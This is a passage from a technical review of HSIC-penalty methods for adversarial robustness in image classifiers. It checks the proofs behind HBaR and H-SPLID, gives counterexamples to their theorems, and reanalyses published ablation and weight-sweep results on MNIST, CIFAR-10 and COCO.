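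The clipping point R is still free. Wang and colleagues set it to σ√(−2 log w(r)), where w is any function that tends to zero with r, so that the clipping error also shrinks faster than r. The result is

E|h(X+δ) − h(X)| ≤ [r d √(−2 log w(r)) M_Z / (σ M_F M_G)] · HSIC(X,Z) + o(r)

for every δ within the radius. They conclude that a sufficiently low HSIC stops an attacker from changing the output much on average.

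### An independent check of the steps

The objections below come from working through the appendix proofs independently, not from a published critique.

The proof of Theorem 2 fails at its third step. Replacing h with −h bounds the absolute value of the average slope, |E[∂h/∂x_i]|. The average absolute slope can be far larger, because positive and negative slopes cancel in the average. For example, if h(x) = sin(5x) and x is standard normal, the slope is 5cos(5x). Its average is 5e^(−12.5), or about 0.00002, but its average absolute value is about 10/π, or 3.2. Only the average absolute value matters for robustness, because shifting x by 0.01 changes the output by about 0.03 on average.

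Greenfeld and Shalit's covariance inequality is missing a square root. The covariance of s(X) and t(Z) is at most the product of the norms of s and t and the Hilbert-Schmidt norm of the cross-covariance operator. HSIC is the square of that Hilbert-Schmidt norm, and Greenfeld and Shalit define it that way, but they state the inequality as if HSIC were the norm itself. When s and t have norm at most 1, the correct bound is √HSIC, which is larger than HSIC when HSIC is between 0 and 1.

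A case with two equally frequent classes confirms this. With a kernel that returns 1 for two items of the same class and 0 otherwise, the HSIC of the class with itself is 0.25. The function that equals 1/√2 on one class and −1/√2 on the other has norm 1, and its covariance with itself is 0.5, the square root of 0.25. Once the square root is restored, HSIC must fall to a hundredth of its value to reduce the limit to a tenth.

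Wang and colleagues also assume universal kernels, whose function spaces contain a function arbitrarily close to any continuous function they consider, and wrongly infer that every bounded continuous function is itself a member after rescaling. For example, a Gaussian kernel's space contains only infinitely smooth functions, so it excludes a network with kinks, such as one built from ReLU units (which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it).

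The argument still fails if the network is approximated by functions in the space, because the norms of these functions can grow without limit as the approximation improves, and the covariance inequality depends on those norms. Greenfeld and Shalit restrict the norm of the functions, which they treat as a measure of complexity, whereas Wang and colleagues restrict only the functions' values.

The gap is large enough to make Theorem 1 false. Let Z = sin(5X) again, and let g return Z unchanged. With Gaussian kernels of width 1 and kernel functions of norm at most 1, all four constants equal 1. The variance of the output is 0.5, but HSIC(X,Z) is only about 0.00004 and its square root about 0.006. The theorem therefore fails whether it uses HSIC or its square root.

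HSIC is low here because the kernel is too wide to detect such a fast oscillation. At higher frequencies HSIC falls further while the output becomes more sensitive, so in this example minimising the input term makes the function easier to attack. Real training may never produce functions like this one, but the theorem does not exclude them.

A weaker statement does hold. If h and g belong to the function spaces,

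Var(h(X)) ≤ ‖h‖ ‖g‖ √HSIC(X,Z),

where ‖h‖ and ‖g‖ are their norms. These norms change during training, so a network can lower HSIC(X,Z) while its norms rise, and the variance need not fall.

The logarithmic factor in Theorem 2 also makes its bound uninformative as r tends to zero. Because w(r) tends to zero, √(−2 log w(r)) grows without limit as r shrinks. The growth is slow. With w(r) = r, the factor is 2.6 at r = 8/255 and 5.3 at r = 0.000001. But for any given smooth network, the average output change divided by r stays below some fixed number, while the bound divided by r goes to infinity. The inequality therefore holds for every smooth network with a non-zero HSIC, robust or not, once r is small enough. At a realistic radius, the remainder o(r) has no stated size.

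Wang and colleagues add that the output is almost constant under small changes to the input if HSIC is small enough compared with the inverse of this growing factor. But a trained network has a single HSIC value, which does not shrink with the attacker's radius. Only an HSIC of zero would satisfy the condition at all radii, and the representation would then be constant.

Even if both theorems were correct as stated, the limit would be too loose for photographs. An accurate, balanced classifier with outputs −1 and +1 has M_X = M_Z = 1, so by Theorem 1, HSIC(X,Z) / (M_F M_G) is at least 1. For a CIFAR image at radius 8/255, the product r·d is about 96. Pixel values between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5. The limit in Theorem 2 is therefore at least 190, even without the logarithmic factor, although the output can change by at most 2. The limit drops below 2 only for radii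 under about a twelfth of one brightness step.

Both theorems use the plain HSIC. The networks in the experiments were probably trained with the normalised version, to which these proofs do not apply.

### The bound for H-SPLID

Miklautz and colleagues prove a similar result for H-SPLID, with Z_s, the salient part of the last hidden layer, in place of Z. They present it as a sharper version of the bound from Wang and colleagues, extended from a single output to k classes. The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution truncated at distance R from the origin. The encoder f is L-Lipschitz, so moving the input by some distance moves the representation by at most L times that distance. B limits the weights of the output layer, and s is the number of salient coordinates.

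For changes δ(x) with a Euclidean length of at most r, Theorem 3.2 is

E‖h(x+δ(x)) − h(x)‖ ≤ [r R B √(ks) (LR + ‖f(0)‖) / (σ² K_F K_G)] · HSIC(X, Z_s) + o(r),

where K_F and K_G limit the values of the kernel functions. The number of salient coordinates matters because it limits how large the output can be. Reducing s from 512 to 128 halves the bound if everything else stays the same.

The proof avoids two of the errors in the earlier one. It treats HSIC as the unsquared norm, which makes the covariance inequality correct for functions of norm 1 or less. It also claims only that the function space comes arbitrarily close to every bounded continuous function, not that it contains them all. However, the plain estimator that Miklautz and colleagues give still estimates the squared norm. Their assumptions also limit the kernel functions' values instead of the functions' norms, so the sin(5x)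 example still applies.

The main objection to Theorem 2 also applies here. Miklautz and colleagues derive a bound on the absolute values of the average slopes, then use it as a bound on the average size of the gradient. The same mistake affects a corollary that bounds the share of inputs at which the gradient exceeds a threshold. For sin(5x) and a threshold of 1, substituting the average slope in this way would put the share at 0.002% or less, when it is actually 87%.

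Truncating the inputs removes the logarithmic factor but adds an error to Stein's identity. The proof includes this error in its o(r) term, but for a fixed R the error shrinks only in proportion to r. The error goes to zero as R grows, but the main part of the bound then increases roughly in proportion to R².

The Lipschitz assumption already gives a stronger kind of guarantee without HSIC. From the same constants,

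‖h(x+δ) − h(x)‖ ≤ B √(ks) L r

for every image, not just on average. The HSIC bound can improve on this only if HSIC(X, Z_s) / (K_F K_G) is below σ²/R². A Gaussian vector with d coordinates typically has length σ√d, and R must exceed this length for the truncation error to be negligible. The ratio must therefore be below 1/d. For the 224 × 224 colour images in most of the H-SPLID experiments, that is about 1/150,000.

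### Averages and guarantees for single images

Theorem 2 and the H-SPLID bound both limit an average over images. As stated, Theorem 2 applies one fixed δ to every image, whereas a real attacker computes a new δ for each. Miklautz and colleagues allow δ to depend on the image.

An average would still be useful if the changes were chosen separately for each image, because robust accuracy is also an average over images. Suppose a classifier's correct outputs all lie at least 1 away from the decision threshold, and the strongest attack changes the output by 0.02 on average. The attack can then flip at most 2% of the correct answers. But we cannot tell from the average which images are at risk, so we cannot use it to certify that any particular image is robust.

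A robustness guarantee for one image requires a limit on how fast the output can change near that image. For example, if h(x) = 0.8 and the output can change by at most 10 times the largest pixel change, an attack that changes each pixel by less than 0.08 cannot change the output's sign.

Like mutual information, HSIC cannot supply such a limit, because it depends only on the network's behaviour on images that the data distribution produces. Changing the network's behaviour on other inputs would not affect HSIC. The Gaussian assumption hides this problem by giving every possible array of pixels some probability, but photographs occupy only a small part of that space. Miklautz and colleagues cite a result by Melamed and colleagues for a simplified two-layer network. When the data lie in a low-dimensional part of the input space, training leaves the weights mostly unchanged in the other directions,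 which attackers can exploit.

HSIC is better suited to distribution shifts than to adversarial attacks, and Greenfeld and Shalit designed their penalty on prediction errors for such shifts. Their theorem bounds the loss on any subset that contains at least a share c of the original images and that a kernel function can describe approximately. The bound's HSIC term is proportional to HSIC/c, so the bound becomes useless as the subset shrinks towards a single image. Attacked images also may not come from the original distribution.

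### Recent theory on compression

Mutual information does not give a firmer result than HSIC, because I(X,Z) is constant or infinite in a network without noise. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, trained MNIST networks under FGSM attacks of different strengths and estimated I(X,Z) by sorting activations into bins. The estimates barely differed between weak and strong attacks. Their own measure, based on how pixels jointly determine the output, did differ, but they do not derive a robustness bound from it. Their strongest attack also had a radius of 1.0, which is large enough to turn any digit into any other, so the comparison is partly between successful and failed training.

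Some forms of compression can make a network easier to fool. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) studies compressible weights, where a few neurons or a few directions dominate each layer. A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, which can stretch some directions more than others. For example, suppose two 100 × 100 matrices each have squared entries that add up to 100. The first stretches all directions equally, by a factor of 1. The second has rank one, so it stretches a single direction by a factor of 10 and discards the other 99. An attacker who aligns a change to the input with that direction changes the second matrix's output ten times as much as the same change would alter the first's.

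Their theorems turn this into an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant of the whole encoder. This limit is the product of the limits for the individual layers, corrected for how well the dominant directions of successive layers line up. For two classes, the average loss under attack exceeds the clean loss by at most the product of the attack radius, this limit and the size of the output weights.

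The argument also depends on experiments, because a higher upper bound does not prove that a network is more fragile. Barsbey and colleagues varied the rank of the weight matrices in a network with two hidden layers and found a correlation of 0.947 between their bound and the measured robustness gap. They also trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 units on MNIST, penalising the sum of its stretch factors while keeping the sum of its squared weights fixed. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy under attack. The attacks also aligned more closely with the dominant directions and moved the representation further relative to its length, as the theory predicts.

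Compressible networks remained at a disadvantage on CIFAR-10 under adversarial training, although it raised robustness overall. However, a common penalty used to remove whole neurons also shrinks the weights, which by itself reduces sensitivity. Barsbey and colleagues found that this benefit competes with the harm from compressibility, and that robustness eventually falls as the penalty increases.

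Earlier findings on whether compressible weights improve robustness are mixed. Barsbey and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues (2018) and Balda and colleagues (2020) among those who argue that sparse networks are more robust. They also cite Savostianova and colleagues (2023), who found that low-rank layers can increase sensitivity, and Feng and colleagues (2025), who found that moderate sparsity can help but excessive sparsity hurts.

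None of this theory is about HSIC(X,Z), and a network can have a low HSIC without having compressible weights. Still, a representation that encodes only the class needs few directions, so a strong penalty on HSIC(X,Z) might concentrate a network's weights in the way that makes it vulnerable. Testing this would require comparing the stretch factors of networks trained with and without the penalty, at the same overall weight size.

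## Experiments that remove the input term or the label term

The variance bound doesn't settle whether the penalty needs its own label term, as Wang and colleagues argue, or whether cross-entropy alone can keep the label information in the hidden layers. Researchers can test this by training the same network several times and leaving out a different part of the loss each time. In the published tests, cross-entropy alone preserves accuracy when the input term is weak. When the input term is stronger, several networks trained on clean images lose much or all of their accuracy unless the loss also has a label term. Under adversarial training, the label term matters a great deal on CIFAR-10 but only a little on MNIST.

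### Training on clean images

Wang and colleagues removed the three parts of HBaR's loss in turn, using LeNet, a four-layer network, on MNIST and ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10. The remaining parts kept their weights from the full loss (λx = 1 and λy = 50 on MNIST, λx = 0.006 and λy = 0.05 on CIFAR-10). The PGD attack took 40 steps on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10. Accuracies are in per cent.

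| Dataset | Parts of the loss | HSIC(X, Z_M) | HSIC(Y, Z_M) | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy only | 3.45 | 4.76 | 95.32 | 8.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy and input term | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.03 | 10.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy and label term | 43.71 | 8.93 | 95.50 | 1.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | Input and label terms only | 44.37 | 8.72 | 19.30 | 8.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | All three | 6.07 | 8.30 | 95.35 | 34.85 |
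| MNIST | Cross-entropy only | 45.29 | 8.73 | 99.23 | 0.00 |
| MNIST | Cross-entropy and input term | 0.00 | 0.00 | 11.38 | 10.00 |
| MNIST | Cross-entropy and label term | 56.38 | 9.00 | 99.33 | 0.00 |
| MNIST | Input and label terms only | 16.45 | 8.65 | 30.08 | 9.47 |
| MNIST | All three | 15.68 | 8.89 | 98.90 | 8.33 |

On CIFAR-10, neither term is useful without the other. The label term alone lowers robust accuracy from 8.57% to 1.90%. With the input term alone, the network classifies about 10% of images correctly, with or without an attack. Using both terms raises robust accuracy to 34.85% without changing clean accuracy, although measuring robustness with a single PGD attack may overstate it.

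The two networks trained without a label term collapsed to nearly constant classifiers. Their last hidden layer has an HSIC of 0.00 with both the image and the label. On MNIST, their clean accuracy of 11.38% is within three test images of the accuracy of always predicting "1". The PGD accuracy of about 10% in these rows therefore does not indicate robustness.

The MNIST rows cannot show which term improves robustness, because no version of the loss made the model robust. The full loss reaches 8.33% accuracy under PGD, which is lower than a classifier that always predicts the same class would score. Wang and colleagues write that the three parts together achieve both high clean accuracy and robustness, but in this experiment they do so only on CIFAR-10.

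Accuracy probably falls in the rows without cross-entropy because nothing in the training matches each output score to its class. HSIC stays the same if "cat" and "truck" swap places, so it cannot do this. Little label information seems to be lost, since the HSIC with the label is 8.65 on MNIST and 8.72 on CIFAR-10, close to the maximum of 9, and Z_M still separates the classes well. Training one more layer with cross-entropy, as Ma and colleagues did, would show how much of the 70-point drop in clean accuracy on MNIST comes from the output layer.

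Wang and colleagues chose the weights for the full loss and did not adjust them after removing a term. On CIFAR-10, they report only one network trained on clean images with the input term and no label term, at λx = 0.006. A smaller λx might have avoided the collapse and still improved robustness. They also give no error bars for these results, so the spread between training runs is unknown.

### A weaker input term

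For MNIST, Wang and colleagues did train networks with smaller input terms and no label term:

| λx (with λy = 0) | HSIC(X, Z_M) | HSIC(Y, Z_M) | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.29 | 8.73 | 99.23 | 0.00 |
| 0.0001 | 21.71 | 8.01 | 99.28 | 0.00 |
| 0.001 | 5.82 | 6.57 | 99.36 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 3.22 | 4.28 | 99.13 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 11.38 | 10.00 |

Cross-entropy alone prevents a collapse up to λx = 0.01. The HSIC between the hidden representation and the image falls to a fourteenth of its original value, while clean accuracy changes by about a tenth of a point. The claim that an input term needs a label term to preserve accuracy therefore holds at λx = 1 but not at λx = 0.01.

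The HSIC with the label halves over the same range, from 8.73 to 4.28, but the network loses almost no label information. Fano's inequality gives the minimum label information a representation must hold for a given error rate. With ten equally frequent classes and an accuracy of 99.13%, Z_M must hold at least 3.22 of the 3.32 bits that identify the digit.

A possible explanation is that the normalised HSIC, which probably produced these values, gives little weight to directions with little variation. The input term may therefore have moved the classes closer together without mixing them. The output layer can still tell them apart by using larger weights, but an attacker then needs only a small change in Z_M to move an image into another class. The label term would then help by penalising the network for shrinking the differences between classes, so the network would have to reduce its dependence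 on the image in some other way. None of the removal experiments tests this explanation directly.

The relative sizes of the loss terms explain the collapse at λx = 1. A constant classifier has a cross-entropy of 2.30 and an input penalty of zero. If the network kept the representation it had at λx = 0.01, the last hidden layer alone would add 3.22 to the loss, and the other layers would add more. Unless the network can classify digits with a much lower HSIC, the constant classifier has the lower total loss.

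The same calculation is inconclusive for CIFAR-10. At λx = 0.006, the last hidden layer of the cross-entropy network would add only 0.02 to the loss. A constant classifier would have a lower loss only if the HSIC values of all the layers added up to more than about 383. That is possible with 18 layers, but Wang and colleagues report the value for only the last one. The constant classifier may have been the best available solution, or training may have got stuck there early on. If training got stuck, a designer might avoid the collapse without a label term, for example by training with cross-entropy first and adding the input term later.

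Avoiding a collapse isn't enough for robustness, since all the MNIST networks that kept their accuracy without a label term scored 0.00% under PGD. At λx = 0.01, adding a label term with λy = 0.5 raised this to 5.00%, which is only half the accuracy of a constant classifier. Without an input term, the label term didn't help, and PGD accuracy was 0.00% at both λy = 1 and λy = 50.

### Removing a term under adversarial training

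Adversarial training gives the network another source of robustness, so a removal experiment can detect smaller effects. Wang and colleagues trained a 28-layer network (WideResNet-28-10) on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and the small LeNet on MNIST. They set the weights to λx = 0.0001 and λy = 0.0005 on CIFAR-10, and to λx = 0.003 and λy = 0.001 on MNIST.

| Dataset | Measure | Neither term | Input only | Label only | Both |
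|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 85.66 | 80.19 | 84.74 | 85.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | 55.67 | 49.49 | 55.00 | 56.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 52.71 | 45.33 | 51.50 | 53.53 |
| MNIST | Clean | 98.40 | 98.92 | 98.86 | 98.66 |
| MNIST | PGD, 40 steps | 89.63 | 93.05 | 91.77 | 94.35 |
| MNIST | AutoAttack | 86.62 | 90.95 | 88.21 | 91.57 |

The caption of the MNIST removal table names TRADES as the training method, but this is probably a mistake. Every number in the row with both terms matches the paper's result for HBaR with PGD training, and the weights match too. The "neither" column above therefore uses the PGD-training baseline. If the baseline were TRADES alone, which reaches 89.66% under AutoAttack, the label term alone would lower robust accuracy instead of raising it.

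On CIFAR-10, the input term alone lowers AutoAttack accuracy by 7.4 points and clean accuracy by 5.5 points. The label term alone lowers them by 1.2 and 0.9 points. Using both terms raises AutoAttack accuracy by 0.8 points and leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged. If their effects were additive, using both would have lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 8.6 points.

On MNIST, the input term provides most of the benefit, raising AutoAttack accuracy by 4.3 of the 5.0 points that both terms achieve together. Adding the label term contributes another 0.6 points but lowers clean accuracy by 0.3 points. Cross-entropy on attacked images is enough to keep the label information here, which is consistent with the small weights in this setting. Dropping the label term would therefore simplify the method with little loss of robustness.

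The CIFAR-10 result for the input term needs confirmation, because the penalty is very small. With batches of 128 images, the normalised HSIC of a layer cannot exceed 127. Even with all 28 layers at that limit, the input term would add less than 0.36 to the loss, and the real values are likely to be much lower. Yet clean accuracy fell by 5.5 points. A term this small could still disturb training, but a single bad training run could also explain the drop. For the networks with both terms and with neither, Wang and colleagues averaged five runs, and the AutoAttack results had standard deviations below 0.2 points. They give no such figures for the networks with only one term.

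The experiments on the two datasets also differ in more than their images. The CIFAR-10 network has seven times as many layers as the MNIST network, so its penalty sums over more of them. The ratio of λx to λy is 1 to 5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 to 1 on MNIST, and the training methods differ. The experiments do not separate the effects of these differences.

### Removals from IB-RAR and H-SPLID

Xu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with IB-RAR, which combines HSIC terms like HBaR's with a mask that switches off the channels least related to the label. They trained two networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and attacked them with ten steps of PGD.

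| Parts of the method | VGG16 clean | VGG16 PGD | ResNet-18 clean | ResNet-18 PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 89.99 | 0.10 | 92.19 | 0.00 |
| Cross-entropy and input term | 41.69 | 0.16 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Cross-entropy and label term | 91.50 | 0.06 | 92.75 | 0.00 |
| Cross-entropy and both terms | 92.03 | 12.39 | 93.32 | 3.85 |
| Cross-entropy and mask | 89.41 | 0.16 | 92.41 | 0.00 |
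| Everything | 91.50 | 35.86 | 93.13 | 5.37 |

These results match the pattern in HBaR's CIFAR-10 experiment. Without a label term, ResNet-18's accuracy collapses completely and VGG16's falls by more than half. Without an input term, both networks classify clean images well but fail under PGD. Only the two terms together raise PGD accuracy while preserving clean accuracy.

But the size of the benefit varies a lot. For ResNet-18, the two terms bring PGD accuracy to 3.85%, far below the 34.85% that Wang and colleagues report for the same architecture with HBaR. For VGG16, about two thirds of the final 35.86% appears only when the mask is added to the two terms. The mask does almost nothing by itself, so this part of the gain comes from combining it with the terms and cannot be attributed to the label term or the input term alone.

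The label term also shows why the choice of attack matters. Used alone, it raises VGG16's accuracy under the single-step FGSM attack from 11.80% to 31.66%, but the same network scores 0.06% under PGD, which takes multiple steps. The label term makes a single gradient step less effective, but an attack that takes more steps can still find adversarial examples.

Xu and colleagues do not list separate weights for the removal experiment, so the strength of its input term is unclear. They explain that the input weight should be smaller than the label weight, and set it to a tenth of the label weight. But they report the opposite ratio for their adversarial training results, with an input weight of 1.0 and a label weight of 0.1 for VGG16. If the input weight was that large in the removal experiment, the loss of accuracy without a label term is less surprising.

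In H-SPLID, Miklautz and colleagues removed terms in groups. They tested a ResNet-18 on COCO photographs of bears, elephants, giraffes and zebras, using a PGD attack on the whole image at radius 2/255. Accuracy under attack was 35.29% with cross-entropy alone, 44.12% with the two distance penalties added, 45.87% with the two HSIC terms added instead, and 58.44% with the full method. Clean accuracy stayed above 96% throughout.

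This experiment cannot isolate the effect of HBaR's label term, because H-SPLID's label term has the opposite sign and acts only on the coordinates that the output layer does not use. But in the version with cross-entropy and the two HSIC terms, cross-entropy is the only part of the loss that rewards label information in the salient coordinates. That network reached 96.74% clean accuracy, and its accuracy under attack rose by more than ten points. A penalty on HSIC with the image can therefore improve robustness without a term that raises HSIC with the label.

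Two features of the set-up may explain why this network didn't collapse. Miklautz and colleagues tuned the weights separately for each combination of terms, so they never used an input-term weight chosen for a different loss. They also trained the network with cross-entropy for 100 epochs before adding the penalties, so it could already classify the images when the input term took effect. Training HBaR on a similar schedule could show whether its collapse on CIFAR-10 is avoidable. The H-SPLID comparison also has weaknesses, since it uses a small radius, four classes and PGD without AutoAttack.

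### Whether cross-entropy is enough

The case for cross-entropy is that it already serves as a label term. On MNIST, it preserved almost all of the label information while the HSIC with the image fell steeply. Weakening the input term by lowering λx has much the same effect as giving cross-entropy more weight, so a designer can always protect accuracy this way.

A separate label term may be useful because an input term weak enough for cross-entropy to counteract may be too weak to improve robustness, as it was on MNIST with clean images. The HSIC label term also acts directly on every layer. A stronger test would replace it with another term that does the same, such as the cross-entropy of a small classifier attached to each layer. If robust accuracy stayed the same, the benefit would come from label information in the hidden layers rather than from HSIC specifically.

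Removing cross-entropy instead creates problems that a label term cannot fix. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, studied networks without noise that minimise only I(X,Z) − β I(Y,Z). They point out that I(X,Z) is infinite in some cases, and that with a finite training set the mutual information changes only when two images that had different representations come to share one, or the reverse. Small changes to the weights usually do neither, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide training.

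Amjad and Geiger also show that the bottleneck objective does not distinguish robust networks from fragile ones. In one of their examples, each input has two coordinates. Inputs of the first class lie along the horizontal axis, between 0 and 0.5, and inputs of the second class lie along the vertical axis, between 0.5 and 1. One network outputs the sum of the coordinates and another outputs only the vertical coordinate. The objective has the same value for both. But adding 0.02 to each coordinate of the first-class input (0.48, 0) raises the sum to 0.52, so the first network, with its threshold at 0.5, misclassifies it. The second network, with a threshold at 0.25, would tolerate a change more than ten times as large.

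Wang and colleagues cite Amjad and Geiger for a result similar to what they found when they removed terms from their own objective, but the connection is loose because HSIC behaves differently from mutual information. HSIC depends on the distances between representations, so it has a useful gradient and can distinguish some networks that mutual information cannot. Using it is close to Amjad and Geiger's recommendation to replace mutual information with a better-behaved quantity. They also recommend including the decision rule in the objective, so that the class is easy to read from the network's output. Cross-entropy does this, and its absence explains the low clean accuracy of the networks trained on the HSIC terms alone. With a probabilistic decision rule in place, Amjad and Geiger question the value of the compression term and suggest choosing its weight more carefully or dropping it.

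Another objection to cross-entropy is that it lets a network ignore most of what distinguishes the classes, which Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They looked for images that a person would put in a new class but for which the network's output stays exactly the same, the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples.

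To find such pictures, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backwards, because each image corresponds to exactly one list of numbers and each list to one image. The first numbers in the list are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. They combined the class scores of one image with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first. This worked on MNIST and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On MNIST, a second classifier that saw only the ignored numbers was more accurate than the original. Training with cross-entropy had made the class scores sufficient for the training task but had left plenty of label information in the ignored numbers.

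The remedy adds a second classifier during training. This classifier is trained to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and the main network is trained to make it fail. Because the main network is reversible, it cannot discard the label information and has to move it into the class scores. An additional likelihood term stabilises training.

Jacobsen and colleagues compared cross-entropy with the new loss on MNIST images that had an extra clue to the class only during training. In one version, the clue was the position of a single pixel. When they removed it at test time, the reversible network's error was 57.09% with cross-entropy and 34.73% with the new loss. In the other version, the clue was the background texture. When they shuffled the textures at test time, the error was 73.71% with cross-entropy and 59.99% with the new loss. They highlight an improvement of up to 38%, but that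 figure comes from a comparison with a different architecture.

HBaR's label term would not obviously solve this problem. If one pixel is enough to identify the class, a representation that encodes only that pixel's information can have as high an HSIC with the label as one based on the shape of the digit. The input term may even make the problem worse, because it rewards a network for discarding all other clues once it has one that is sufficient. H-SPLID's label term comes closer to a solution, since it also removes label information from coordinates that the classifier ignores. But H-SPLID's encoder is not reversible, so it can satisfy the term by discarding the information altogether.

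These experiments study changes in the data between training and use, with no limit on how different an image may look. They show that a network can have high clean accuracy, and nearly all the label information its task requires, while depending on a clue that changing a single pixel can remove. They do not measure accuracy under small l-infinity attacks, so they cannot show whether HBaR needs its label term.

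## Experiments that vary the penalty weight

Varying a penalty's weight shows how precisely a designer must set it, whereas removing the penalty only compares a weight of zero with one other value. For HBaR, the required precision depends on the training method. When training on clean CIFAR-10 images, only three adjacent values of λx, out of ten tested, clearly raise accuracy under PGD. With adversarial training, accuracy hardly changes over the tested range, although that range contains only small weights.

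### HBaR trained on clean images

Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with λy fixed at 0.05 and ten values of λx. They attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD at radius 8/255. Accuracies are percentages.

| λx | λx : λy | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | – | 95.32 | 8.57 |
| 0.001 | 1:50 | 95.36 | 2.91 |
| 0.002 | 1:25 | 95.55 | 2.29 |
| 0.003 | 1:17 | 95.51 | 3.98 |
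| 0.004 | 1:12.5 | 95.45 | 5.23 |
| 0.005 | 1:10 | 95.44 | 23.73 |
| 0.006 | 1:8.3 | 95.35 | 34.85 |
| 0.007 | 1:7.1 | 95.13 | 15.80 |
| 0.008 | 1:6.3 | 95.13 | 8.43 |
| 0.009 | 1:5.6 | 94.70 | 10.83 |
| 0.01 | 1:5 | 92.33 | 2.90 |

The peak is narrow. Lowering λx from 0.006 to 0.005 reduces PGD accuracy by 11 points, and raising it to 0.007 reduces accuracy by 19. Six of the ten settings do worse than cross-entropy alone, and a seventh does only 2.3 points better. A designer who guessed λx within a factor of two of the best value could easily get a less robust network than one trained without the penalty.

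As λx increases to 0.008, PGD accuracy rises from about 3% to 35% and then falls to 8%. Clean accuracy stays within 0.3 points of the unpenalised network's over this range, so it gives almost no indication of the drop in robustness.

The MNIST results look different, with no sharp peak. When λx and λy are raised together at a ratio of 1:50, PGD accuracy rises from 0.03% at λx = 0.001 to 5.00% at 0.01 and 7.72% at 0.1, then stays between 6.99% and 8.33% for λx from 1 to 2. Clean accuracy is about 99% throughout. None of these settings gives useful robustness, since a constant classifier would score about 10%.

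The CIFAR-10 sweep holds λy constant, so raising λx changes the balance between the two HSIC terms. The MNIST sweep holds that balance constant and changes only the strength of the penalty relative to cross-entropy. At λy = 50, the last hidden layer's label term alone is about 445, compared with a cross-entropy of 2.30 for a network that guesses. Doubling both weights from there roughly doubles the whole loss, and Adam, the optimiser in these runs, adjusts its step size to cancel such a change. This probably explains why the curve levels off. A peak could still exist at another ratio, because Wang and colleagues tried only two other ratios on MNIST with both terms present, 1:5 and 1:10, both at λx = 0.001.

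### HBaR with adversarial training

With TRADES on CIFAR-10, the curve is nearly flat. The network here is WideResNet-28-10.

| λx | λy | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 85.66 | 55.67 | 52.71 |
| 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 85.37 | 56.43 | 53.40 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 85.61 | 56.51 | 53.53 |
| 0.0005 | 0.005 | 84.42 | 55.95 | 52.66 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 85.70 | 55.74 | 52.78 |

AutoAttack accuracy stays between 52.66% and 53.53% as λx varies twentyfold. The two weaker penalties raise accuracy by 0.7 to 0.8 points over TRADES alone, and the two stronger ones change it by at most 0.1 points. The stronger settings raise λx and λy together, so the grid does not separate the effects of the two weights.

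This sweep does not show that adversarial training removes the peak, because its highest λx and λy are a sixth and a tenth of the values at which the clean-image network did best. The curve may be flat because the penalty is too weak to affect accuracy. However, setting λy to zero at λx = 0.0001 lowered AutoAttack accuracy to 45.33%, which is evidence against that explanation. If that run is representative, accuracy changes steeply somewhere between λy = 0 and 0.0005, where the sweep has no points.

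On MNIST, the penalty helps more and is easy to tune. Nine settings, with λx from 0.0004 to 0.003 and λy from 0.0002 to 0.001, give AutoAttack accuracies between 90.56% and 91.57%, compared with 86.62% for PGD training alone. With λy at 0.0002, accuracy rises steadily from 90.56% to 91.37% as λx increases from 0.0004 to 0.001. No setting is strong enough to bring accuracy back down to the baseline, so the upper end of the useful range is unknown.

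### The recommended ratios and the missing error bars

Based on these sweeps, Wang and colleagues recommend a λx to λy ratio between 1:5 and 1:10 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with or without adversarial training. For MNIST, they recommend about 5:1 with adversarial training, and λx = 1 and λy = 50 without it. They say the last choice was inspired by the layer-by-layer method of Ma and colleagues, which used a ratio of 1:500.

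A ratio alone is not enough to set the weights. In the CIFAR-10 sweep on clean images, the recommended range includes both the best result, 34.85%, and one of the worst, 2.90% at exactly 1:5. The MNIST advice also conflicts with other parts of the paper. The best setting in the MNIST sweep with adversarial training has a ratio of 3:1. The weights listed for TRADES and MART on MNIST are λx = 0.001 and λy = 0.005, which is 1:5 rather than 5:1.

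Wang and colleagues chose the weights by performance on a validation set, which is a set of images used in neither training nor the final test. They do not say whether "performance" means clean accuracy, accuracy under attack or some combination. They list the same weights for CIFAR-100 as for CIFAR-10 and report no separate sweep for CIFAR-100.

None of the sweeps have error bars. The best row of the TRADES sweep matches a five-run average from the main comparisons. The other rows may be single runs, in which case a gap of a few tenths of a point could be noise.

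With 10,000 test images, the standard error of the accuracy at the CIFAR-10 peak, which is near 35%, is only about half a point. Variation between training runs could be much larger. The rise from 8.43% to 10.83% and the fall to 2.90% at the end of the sweep suggest that individual results can be off by several points.

The three high values are adjacent, which is some evidence that the peak is more than luck. If three lucky runs had fallen at random among the ten settings, they would be adjacent in 8 of 120 possible arrangements, or about 7% of the time. Repeating the runs would give much stronger evidence.

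The flat part of the MNIST curve gives a rough estimate of the noise. The five settings from λx = 1 upwards should behave almost identically, and their PGD accuracies have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. This estimate may not apply to CIFAR-10, where the network is deeper and the ratio seems to matter more.

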